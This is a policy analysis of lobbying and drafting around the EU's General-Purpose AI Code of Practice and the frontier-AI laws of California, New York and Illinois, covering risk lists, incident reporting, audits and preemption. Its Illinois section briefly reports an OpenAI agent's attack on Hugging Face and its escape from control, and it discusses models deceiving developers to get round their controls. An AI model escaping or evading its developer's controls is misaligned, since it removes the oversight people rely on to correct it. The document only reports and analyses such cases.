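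Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions plans for it. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends free expression, said the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Those stakeholders did heavily outnumber developers among the participants, but they had no meetings with the drafters comparable to those the developers had.

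### From six mandatory risks to four

The table shows which risks each version told developers to treat as systemic, and what it asked of them about everything else.

| Version | Mandatory risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Developers "may identify" more |
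| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; manipulation; large-scale, illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Developers "commit to considering" a further list |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; manipulation; loss of control | A list for "potential consideration" |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | The same four | Developers must consider a broad list and keep the risks that meet three conditions |

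Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) asked readers of *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* which criteria should decide whether a risk was systemic. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, replied that the drafters were already weighing probability against severity without saying how, and asked for an explicit comparison based on evidence. It also wanted to broaden the description of discrimination by removing the words "large-scale", because there was good evidence of bias in current models and companies would use these models for many kinds of decisions.

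The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) set out the drafters' criteria. Some came from the Act's definition, and others concerned the harm itself, such as how fast it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. The rest were practical, covering whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a model developer can assess it, and whether anyone has already done so. Discrimination stayed on the list. Its description mentioned firms that build products on a biased model, "potentially transferring illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems". In the hiring example, the developer would have had to consider whether its model disadvantaged women across all the recruitment tools built on it.

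The second draft also introduced a section called "Additional risks for consideration", which covered subjects including privacy, critical infrastructure, child sexual abuse material and the environment. For these risks the section was a small improvement, because the first draft had only allowed developers to consider harms such as privacy infringements, while the second committed them to doing so. Critics nevertheless saw a hierarchy that made fundamental rights optional. The section also gave the drafters a way to weaken the Code, since they could move mandatory risks into it.

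Some outsiders thought the process was going well at this point. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage placed the text somewhere between bureaucratic overreach and surrender to industry, and said the changes showed "a genuine desire to balance various factors".

In March the drafters moved discrimination to the optional list. This was a substantive change, although the opening statement of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says they focused mainly on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), developers now had to consider discrimination only where it was reasonably foreseeable, and to select it for further assessment only if it was "specific to the high impact capabilities" of their models. The third draft required developers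 to define an unacceptable level of risk, and to plan for holding a model back, only for the risks they had selected. Outside assessors would not have to check whether a developer had wrongly left a risk out.

### The request from Google and Microsoft

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged among the optional risks. The campaigners conclude that the companies coordinated their positions, although both could have taken the shared wording from a trade association.

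The drafts confirm the change the campaigners describe. Assessing the risk of discrimination was mandatory in the December draft and optional in the March one. The investigation gives no dates for the papers, but the phrase it quotes is the heading from the second draft, so the companies probably wrote them between 19 December and 11 March. Apart from the missing dates, the claim passes the first three parts of the four-part test of influence, so it is better supported than most of the campaigners' claims about the AI Act.

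Other reasons for the change are harder to rule out. The drafters had a legal argument, based on wording in the Act that they had already cited in December. There was also political pressure to lighten the rules. In February, President Trump signed an order threatening tariffs on countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. The same month, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology policy, promised that the Code would add no "extra burden".

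The drafters also wanted the Code to match what companies already did. *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter from groups including Article 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, quotes an explanation that the change would "make the AI Act compliance as easy as possible" by adopting a framework that "many companies are already using". The signatories object that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited meaningfully attempts to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's leave out bias. If the drafters took their list partly from these frameworks, the companies influenced it before they sent any letters, through the kind of agenda-setting that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

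Google and Microsoft also had opportunities to make their request directly. The chairs planned a workshop with developers for the week of 20 January and one with government representatives for the week after. The workshop minutes would show whether anyone raised discrimination and how the drafters answered.

The final Code includes provisions that developers opposed. Hugging Face, in its comments on the third draft (*EU AI Act*), called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard, and complained that smaller, open developers had no scientifically established way to test for it. The drafters kept loss of control as a mandatory risk. The final text also includes outside evaluation of models, which the industry resisted.

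### Two readings of Article 3(65)

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products other firms build.

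The drafters gave most weight to the wording about capabilities. A small, old language model can rank women's CVs below men's, so on this reading biased ranking isn't specific to advanced models. Only a very capable model, however, could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The drafters also thought that the risks they had made optional were better dealt with by other rules, including the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its laws on large online platforms. In the hiring example, the software firm would check for discrimination under the Act's high-risk rules.

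On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen to protest. Seven were current or former members of Parliament, from four political groups, and the eighth was Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the Council during Spain's presidency. They wrote that making the assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". On their reading, the Act uses capabilities and reach to decide which models fall under the strict rules, and the developer of any such model must then assess every systemic risk it may pose, including those to fundamental rights. They thought the drafters had confused the test for models with the definition of risks. Axel Voss signed, although he had opposed a broad definition of high-risk systems in 2023.

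The Act's wording weakens the negotiators' argument. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of a model, and a separate article says which models the rules cover. If any harm to fundamental rights from a covered model counted as systemic, the quoted phrase would have no effect. The text the negotiators agreed on is stronger evidence of the Act's meaning than their memory of what they intended.

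The drafters' reading is hard to reconcile with Recital 110. Recitals explain a law's purpose and create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret unclear wording. This one mentions "discriminatory content" among the effects of systemic risks and refers to models that cause harmful bias against communities. It also says that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". A risk that increases with capability can also exist in a milder form in weaker models. The drafters accepted this for their own four risks. Small models can also write propaganda or simple malicious code, but the drafters counted manipulation and cyber offence as systemic because advanced models make them much worse.

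The same test could apply to discrimination, where the result would depend on evidence about bias in large models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reviews that evidence and finds it mixed. Training with human feedback can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias seems to have grown with size in Meta's and OpenAI's model families. One large study found that greater scale does not guarantee more fairness. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against people who used it, which would be a bias that grew with capability.

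The same review concludes that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, mainly because firms use the most advanced models for the widest range of tasks. This argument concerns the models' reach, which the definition treats separately from their capabilities. It satisfies the condition about capabilities only if firms adopt the models widely because of what they can do, which is often true but hard to show for a particular harm. The review also argues that discrimination affects the market itself, since biased hiring prevents employers from finding the best workers.

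Invented facts are a harder case for the Act than discrimination. In one study that the review cites, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 made up information in 40% of cases and the more advanced GPT-4 in 29%. If only harms that get worse with capability can be systemic, false information from chatbots may never qualify, however many people believe it. The definition's scope also changes as newer models become the "most advanced". An ability that is exceptional one year may be ordinary the next, so a risk linked to it could stop being systemic while remaining just as dangerous.

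Existing laws leave gaps in covering the optional risks, contrary to the drafters' other argument. A general chatbot that gives women worse salary advice than men is probably not a high-risk system, so no firm would have to test it for bias under the high-risk rules. CDT adds that even the maker of a high-risk product must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users technical information. A software firm that builds on another company's model usually can't retrain it. The platform law requires a risk assessment only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared models to car engines, whose makers must meet safety standards so that nobody has to certify the engine again in every car. Google had used a crash-test comparison in 2023 to argue the opposite.

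Neither side's reading fits both the article and the recital. The Act doesn't make every form of discrimination a systemic risk, but it also gives no reason to make considering discrimination optional. A developer should have to assess whether its model's abilities make discrimination substantially worse or easier to spread, and explain its conclusion. The final Code comes closer to requiring this than the third draft did.

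The negotiators also argued that only the legislature can settle such an essential question. This objection is legally weaker because the Code doesn't change the Act. Signatories recognise that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office could still adopt a broader reading, and a court could require one.

### What the final safety chapter requires

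The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires each signatory to write a framework that sets out levels of risk, the safeguards needed at each level and an estimate of when its models will reach the next level. The signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days after the framework is confirmed, and must review the framework at least once a year after releasing a model.

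Before releasing a model, a company goes through four steps:

1. identify the systemic risks
2. analyse each one, including by testing the model
3. decide whether the risks are acceptable
4. if they are not, add safeguards and start again

The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them in the framework. The chapter also requires independent outside evaluators, which goes further than Article 55. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a company can avoid this requirement only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

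Every signatory has to take these four "specified" risks through all the steps:

- **Weapons.** The model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to obtain such weapons.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
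- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could be used to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions.

The company must also list other risks that could stem from its model and be systemic. It must draw on the chapter's examples, which include non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power and intimate images made without consent. The company then analyses the nature and sources of the listed risks. A risk is systemic only if it meets the three conditions in Article 3(65), which the chapter calls "essential characteristics". The company must analyse any risk that meets them as it would the four specified risks.

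Suppose hundreds of recruitment tools use the same model. The model's developer has to consider discrimination, because the chapter names it. The developer will probably conclude that the effects are significant and spread through many products. It then has to decide whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. If it finds that older models rank women just as unfairly, it can stop there, leaving the software firms and employers to deal with the problem. If its tests show that the new model infers applicants' sex from clues that weaker models miss, it would have good reason to continue through the remaining steps.

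The final text is therefore stricter than the third draft, which listed these risks only for "potential consideration", but weaker than the second, which treated large-scale, illegal discrimination as systemic from the start. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* cites the final Code's mention of discrimination to support its view that the risk is systemic. But the Code mentions discrimination as an example to consider and as a possible source of other risks, and leaves the developer to decide whether it meets the conditions. The AI Office can question that decision, since signatories must report their measures to it.

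From the first draft on, the drafters wanted stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm". The final text cites the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to ignore a possible serious harm. This reasoning explains why loss of control is on the list despite thin evidence, but not why discrimination, for which there is much better evidence, has to meet an extra test.

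### Washington's letter, the Ombudsman and the signatures

In late April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, reports that the letter called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The letter came about six weeks after the drafters had made assessing discrimination risks optional, so it did not cause that change, though earlier American threats may have contributed. The drafters did not shorten the list of mandatory risks afterwards, and they strengthened the wording on the other risks. The duties on model developers took effect on schedule in August.

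The campaigners also complained about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process: the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, and Accenture, a partner of several large model developers, had bought Intellera. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple were corporate members of CEPS, which charged members €15,000 to €30,000 a year. People involved in the process said that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments before the drafters used them.

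Such ties could matter if a summary played down criticism of the consultants' clients, but the investigation gives no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that the ties did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported on 4 June that Corporate Europe Observatory was about to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The outcome of that plan is unclear. The Ombudsman cannot annul a contract or rewrite a text, and the drafters published the final Code five weeks after Kroet's report.

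Developers had the most leverage over the Code at the end, when they decided whether to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the exercise would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures, so the drafters would concede enough to get them. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation.

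Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, IBM and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and later changes did not resolve its objections. Meta has the same duties under the Act as the signatories, but it has to convince the AI Office in some other way that it has assessed the systemic risks of its most capable models.

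## Catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of the most advanced models, but their laws are much narrower than the EU's. They deal only with catastrophes, which lawmakers define by a number of deaths or injuries and a dollar amount, so they do not cover a hiring tool that ranks women unfairly. All three grew out of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. The later laws mostly require developers to publish their precautions and follow them.

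In these laws a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Text | Developers with the main duties | Catastrophe | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audits | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Those whose frontier model cost over $100 million to train | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | 72 hours | Yes | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% |
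| California SB 53, signed in 2025 | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | 15 days | No | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Those that had spent over $100 million on training compute | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | 72 hours | Accounts differ | $10 million, then $30 million |
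| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, signed in 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

After SB 1047 was vetoed, lawmakers doubled the amount of damage that qualifies as a catastrophe. A model's attack on a power grid that caused $700 million in damage would have counted under SB 1047, but it would not count under the three laws unless it also killed or injured enough people. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315, also requires that the harm come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. If a chatbot encouraged sixty people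 to injure themselves in sixty separate conversations, that would not count.

### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would originally have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In the version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, the division would have reviewed a yearly certification from each developer. Developers would also have had to write a "safety and security protocol", a plan for testing their models and preventing catastrophes, and the attorney general could have sued over an inadequate plan before any harm happened. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed outside audits from 2028.

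On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with changes. It agreed that companies had too little incentive to prevent catastrophes, but it did not want officials to decide what counted as good precautions in such a young field. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and although its leaders had spent months on it, they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

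Anthropic proposed that the state require developers to publish a plan, punish dishonesty about it and let each company decide what the plan contains. A developer whose substandard plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that the law should treat models differently from laptops because a developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist, whereas a laptop maker cannot stop one from using its product.

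The committee amended the bill in mid-August. The table shows what became of Anthropic's main requests, then and in SB 53 a year later.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, but another agency took over some of its powers | Met |
| Before any harm, let the state act only over missing or dishonest plans and imminent danger | Partly met | Largely met |
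| Let the quality of a plan count in deciding liability | Met | Not met: no rule on liability |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud computing firms | Not met | Met |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | Not met | Largely met |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for incident reports | Not met | Met |

This is one of the best-documented cases of a developer changing an AI bill, because the date of Anthropic's request is known and the text before and after it is public. Wiener, the bill's author, said that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Other critics had also disliked the new division, so Anthropic was probably not the only cause.

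On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought the cost would be manageable for companies like itself and that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. It still worried that the state could set binding requirements for auditors and that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred. Anthropic also warned that under a law based on transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval.

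### OpenAI's opposition and Newsom's veto

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that weapons risks are a national security matter that federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. It suggested that states instead regulate issues such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. California would then have regulated present harms and left catastrophic risks to the federal government. Anthropic wrote in its own letter that federal rules might be better in theory but that Congress would probably not act in time, and Congress still has not acted.

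Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was mostly fair, since OpenAI mentioned the bill's enforcement provisions only to argue that they should be left to the federal government. OpenAI also warned that companies and engineers would leave the state. But a company could not have avoided the bill by moving its headquarters, because the bill covered any developer that did business in California and met the thresholds, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes.

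Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August objecting to its criminal penalties, its civil liability and its "kill switch" requirement that developers be able to shut down a model. Several Democrats in California's congressional delegation urged Newsom to veto the bill. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

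Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. His main complaint in Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, was that the bill used a model's size and cost to decide whether to cover it. He argued that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

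The complaint about small models is stronger than the argument about use, because developers can obtain similar abilities with less computation. The argument about use works well for harms such as biased hiring, where the danger depends on the employer's decision, but badly for weapons. A chatbot that helps customers choose furniture could also help an amateur make a pathogen, and a rule based only on where the company had deployed it would not address that danger.

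Newsom vetoed the bill but did not adopt OpenAI's main reason for opposing it. He wrote that he disagreed with those who saw no role for California, and that a state law might well be warranted if Congress did not act. His reasoning was closer to the developers' general argument for regulating uses instead of models. He also pointed to more than a dozen bills he had signed in the previous month on "specific, known risks", and wanted any law on catastrophes to be based on evidence about how models were developing.

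### What survived in SB 53

Newsom's expert group published its final report in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders help verify companies' claims. It advised against relying on computing power alone to decide which models a law should cover.

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, had already passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). At that stage it mainly contained whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster, an idea from SB 1047. In July Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports, following the experts' recommendations. Given this sequence, the report probably prompted the additions, though SB 1047 had contained both requirements.

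Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law has no identity checks on cloud customers, no shutdown requirement and no rule that makes developers liable for a catastrophe.

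SB 53 still uses the computation threshold to decide which models it covers, and also considers a company's revenue. Neither criterion depends on how a model is used, so Newsom signed a law with the feature he had criticised most in SB 1047. He may have accepted this because a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light. A developer whose large model performs only basic functions has to publish some documents, but does not risk a lawsuit over whether its precautions were adequate. Another possibility is that the threshold was never his decisive objection.

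The later California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis lists the campaign groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors, and Anthropic as a supporter. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. California's chamber of commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators amended it. OpenAI came to favor the bill only when it looked almost certain to pass, according to Gizmodo.

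Late amendments stopped California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves. They also dropped the requirement to publish risk assessments of models that a developer uses only internally. The developer sends the state a confidential summary instead.

The evidence that developers asked for the removal of SB 1047's duties varies from one duty to another:

- **Incident reports.** Anthropic had asked for 15 days in July 2024. SB 1047 kept 72 hours, and SB 53 allows 15 days. Anthropic's request came first and the number is identical.
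- **Shutdown and criminal penalties.** Andreessen Horowitz had objected to both. Anthropic had also asked legislators to delete criminal penalties.
- **Liability.** Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, but Anthropic had called shared liability the core of its proposal.
- **Outside audits.** Anthropic's July letter did not ask legislators to remove them. An earlier version of SB 53 also included audits, and the trade associations that wanted changes are a more likely source of that cut than Anthropic.

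SB 53 therefore resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal without the part that was meant to make it effective. A developer can be fined for breaking its own plan but not for writing a weak one. Anthropic supported the bill even though this was close to the outcome it had warned Newsom about.

### New York's bargain with its governor

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The bill forbade a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", its term for a catastrophe. A state lawyer could therefore have argued that a company should not have released its model, even if it had followed its own plan.

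Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the agreed changes on 6 January 2026 and she signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Most of the new text came from California's SB 53, and the changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models.

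The fines fell by 90%. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that Governor Hochul had preferred a flat $1 million, so she was at least one source of the reduction. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's main duties, and less than OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the revised act also defines a large developer by its revenue instead of its spending on computation. The bill as passed would have fully covered a start-up that had raised $2 billion, spent $300 million on training a frontier model and earned $50 million in revenue. Under the amended version, the same start-up has only the lighter duties of a small frontier developer, although its model may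 be just as dangerous as a large developer's.

New York kept the 72-hour deadline and gave its Department of Financial Services broad powers to write rules and enforce the law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and by November 2026 the state had opened registration for large developers, The Paypers reported. Unlike the other two states' laws, New York's does not protect whistleblowers.

Commentators blame industry more often for the removal of outside audits than for the removal of any other duty. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York "initially passed" an audit requirement and then "quietly stripped" it after months of negotiations. Transformer, quoted by Miller (2026) in *It's just a bill*, reports that the original version included the requirement and attributes its removal to industry opposition. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs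 Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that New York still requires a single audit, but the law firms that compare the final texts find no audit requirement there.

Neither the NYU centre nor Transformer names a company that asked for the cut or cites a letter requesting it. Their accounts are plausible, because trade associations later fought the same duty in Illinois and the industry's super PAC was already campaigning against the New York bill's sponsor. But without a dated request, the claim does not meet the first part of the four-part test, and the evidence is weaker than for Anthropic's amendments in California.

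### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rival bills in Illinois

In Illinois the two companies began on opposite sides. OpenAI testified for SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February 2026. The bill would have protected a developer from liability if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused $1 billion in damage. To qualify, the developer had to have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol before release, and not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly", so the protection would still have covered harm caused by carelessness.

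In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that courts do not usually consider a company's state of mind when it does something very dangerous. Another professor, Gabriel Weil, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost complete protection in return for a weak requirement. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". In April, OpenAI defended it as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

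In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield. It said it had been "silent" on the shield and had testified for the bill because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to safety. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which made publishing the protocol and the report conditions for the shield. A developer that did not want the protection would not have had to publish either. The bill also required no audits and set no fines for a weak plan.

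Anthropic backed SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which went further than the laws of California or New York. It would bar large developers from using or releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Each developer would need a plan good enough to prevent such a risk if carried out, and an outside auditor would check the company every year. Large chatbot providers would also have to plan for dangers to children. Munis reported that developers would be liable for harm to a child, but the introduced text provided only for fines, up to $50,000 for a chatbot provider.

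SB 3261 then became the basis of SB 315, which both companies endorsed in May. The Senate passed it on 21 May after four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Schweikert reported that the House vote was unanimous. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Legislators had made several changes to Anthropic's preferred bill along the way:

- They removed the ban on dangerous models and the requirement that a plan be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk.
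- They removed the duties on child safety.
- They shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, and raised the fine for repeat violations to $3 million.
- They narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Loss of control now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, whereas SB 3261 also covered cases that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

The last change matters for events like the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face. Nobody died, so the agent's escape would not count as loss of control under SB 315. The developer would have to report it only if it fell under another heading, for instance if the model had deceived the company to get round its controls and had shown a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under SB 3261, the event would have been much easier to classify as reportable. OpenAI later asked for a federal duty to give notice when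 a model gets round security controls, which would fill this gap.

The published drafts do not show who asked for these cuts. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in the same period, so its support may have depended on the cuts, but the OpenAI testimony that Miller quotes is about liability. In 2024 Anthropic had opposed enforcement before any harm occurred, yet it had supported SB 3261 with the ban in it. The change to the deadline went against what Anthropic had wanted in 2024.

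On liability, Illinois ended up between SB 1047, which would have strengthened catastrophe victims' right to sue developers for negligence, and SB 3444, which would have removed it. Only the attorney general can sue for fines under Illinois's SB 315, and individuals cannot sue under it. Wilson Sonsini notes that individuals cannot sue under New York's act either. But SB 315 leaves existing legal remedies intact, so victims could still sue a developer for negligence under ordinary law.

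### What the Illinois auditors will check

The main duty in SB 315 that the other two laws lack is outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted them, but TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress did not. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The trade groups were right that no established profession of AI auditors exists. The NYU centre replies that the audits start only in 2028, which gives companies and auditors time to develop methods, and that the law will speed this up by creating demand.

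The audit also requires less judgment than Linero suggested. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirements on its own framework. The auditor does not decide whether the model is safe or the safeguards are adequate. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

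If a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model could help with biological weapons, an auditor can ask for the contracts and test results and report any models the company skipped. A company cannot break a framework that says only that it "may" consult outside experts, and the NYU centre finds such wording in several existing frameworks. SB 3261 would have required auditors to report any passage too unclear to check, but legislators left that requirement out of SB 315. Developers can therefore reduce what an audit will find by promising less, although they must publish and justify any material change to a framework.

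Illinois also prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply with equivalent federal rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal rules include outside audits at least as strict as Illinois's. California and New York set no such condition.

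## The campaign for one federal law in place of state laws

Congress could override Illinois's law, including its condition on audits. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject even where no conflict exists, and AI developers have been asking it to do so for AI since early 2025.

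The effect of a federal law on state laws would depend on its wording. New York and Illinois, for example, give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. If a federal law allowed 15 days and Congress made that a "floor", a minimum that states may exceed, the 72-hour deadlines would stand. If Congress made it a "ceiling", which states may not exceed, the 72-hour deadlines would no longer apply. If the federal law did not mention state laws, a developer could obey both by reporting within 72 hours, so a court would probably find no conflict.

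Preemption also affects which harms the law covers, and the early proposals would have removed far more rules than they added. States regulate biased hiring, personal data and children's chatbots under separate laws from those on catastrophic risk. If Congress overrode every state AI law but gave developers duties only on catastrophes, nothing would replace the state rules on hiring, privacy and chatbots.

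### A ten-year moratorium

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an attempt to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Republicans put the moratorium into their budget bill, and the House passed it. *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) describes the Senate's version, under which states that enforced AI rules would have lost federal funding. Alan Butler heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposes preemption. The moratorium contained no federal rules for AI developers.

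Technology companies wanted the moratorium. That spring, OpenAI, Google and Meta had complained to the White House about state rules, and Butler dates the industry's complaints about a "patchwork" to the privacy law that Californians adopted in 2020. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, and 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it. Groups representing workers and consumers also opposed it, arguing that it would take away tools that states were already using.

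On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Semafor attributes the defeat to opposition inside the Republican Party. That is plausible, because a budget bill needs only a simple majority, so the Democrats could not have stopped the moratorium alone. Cruz said in September that the idea was "not at all dead", but an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

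### The executive order and the White House framework

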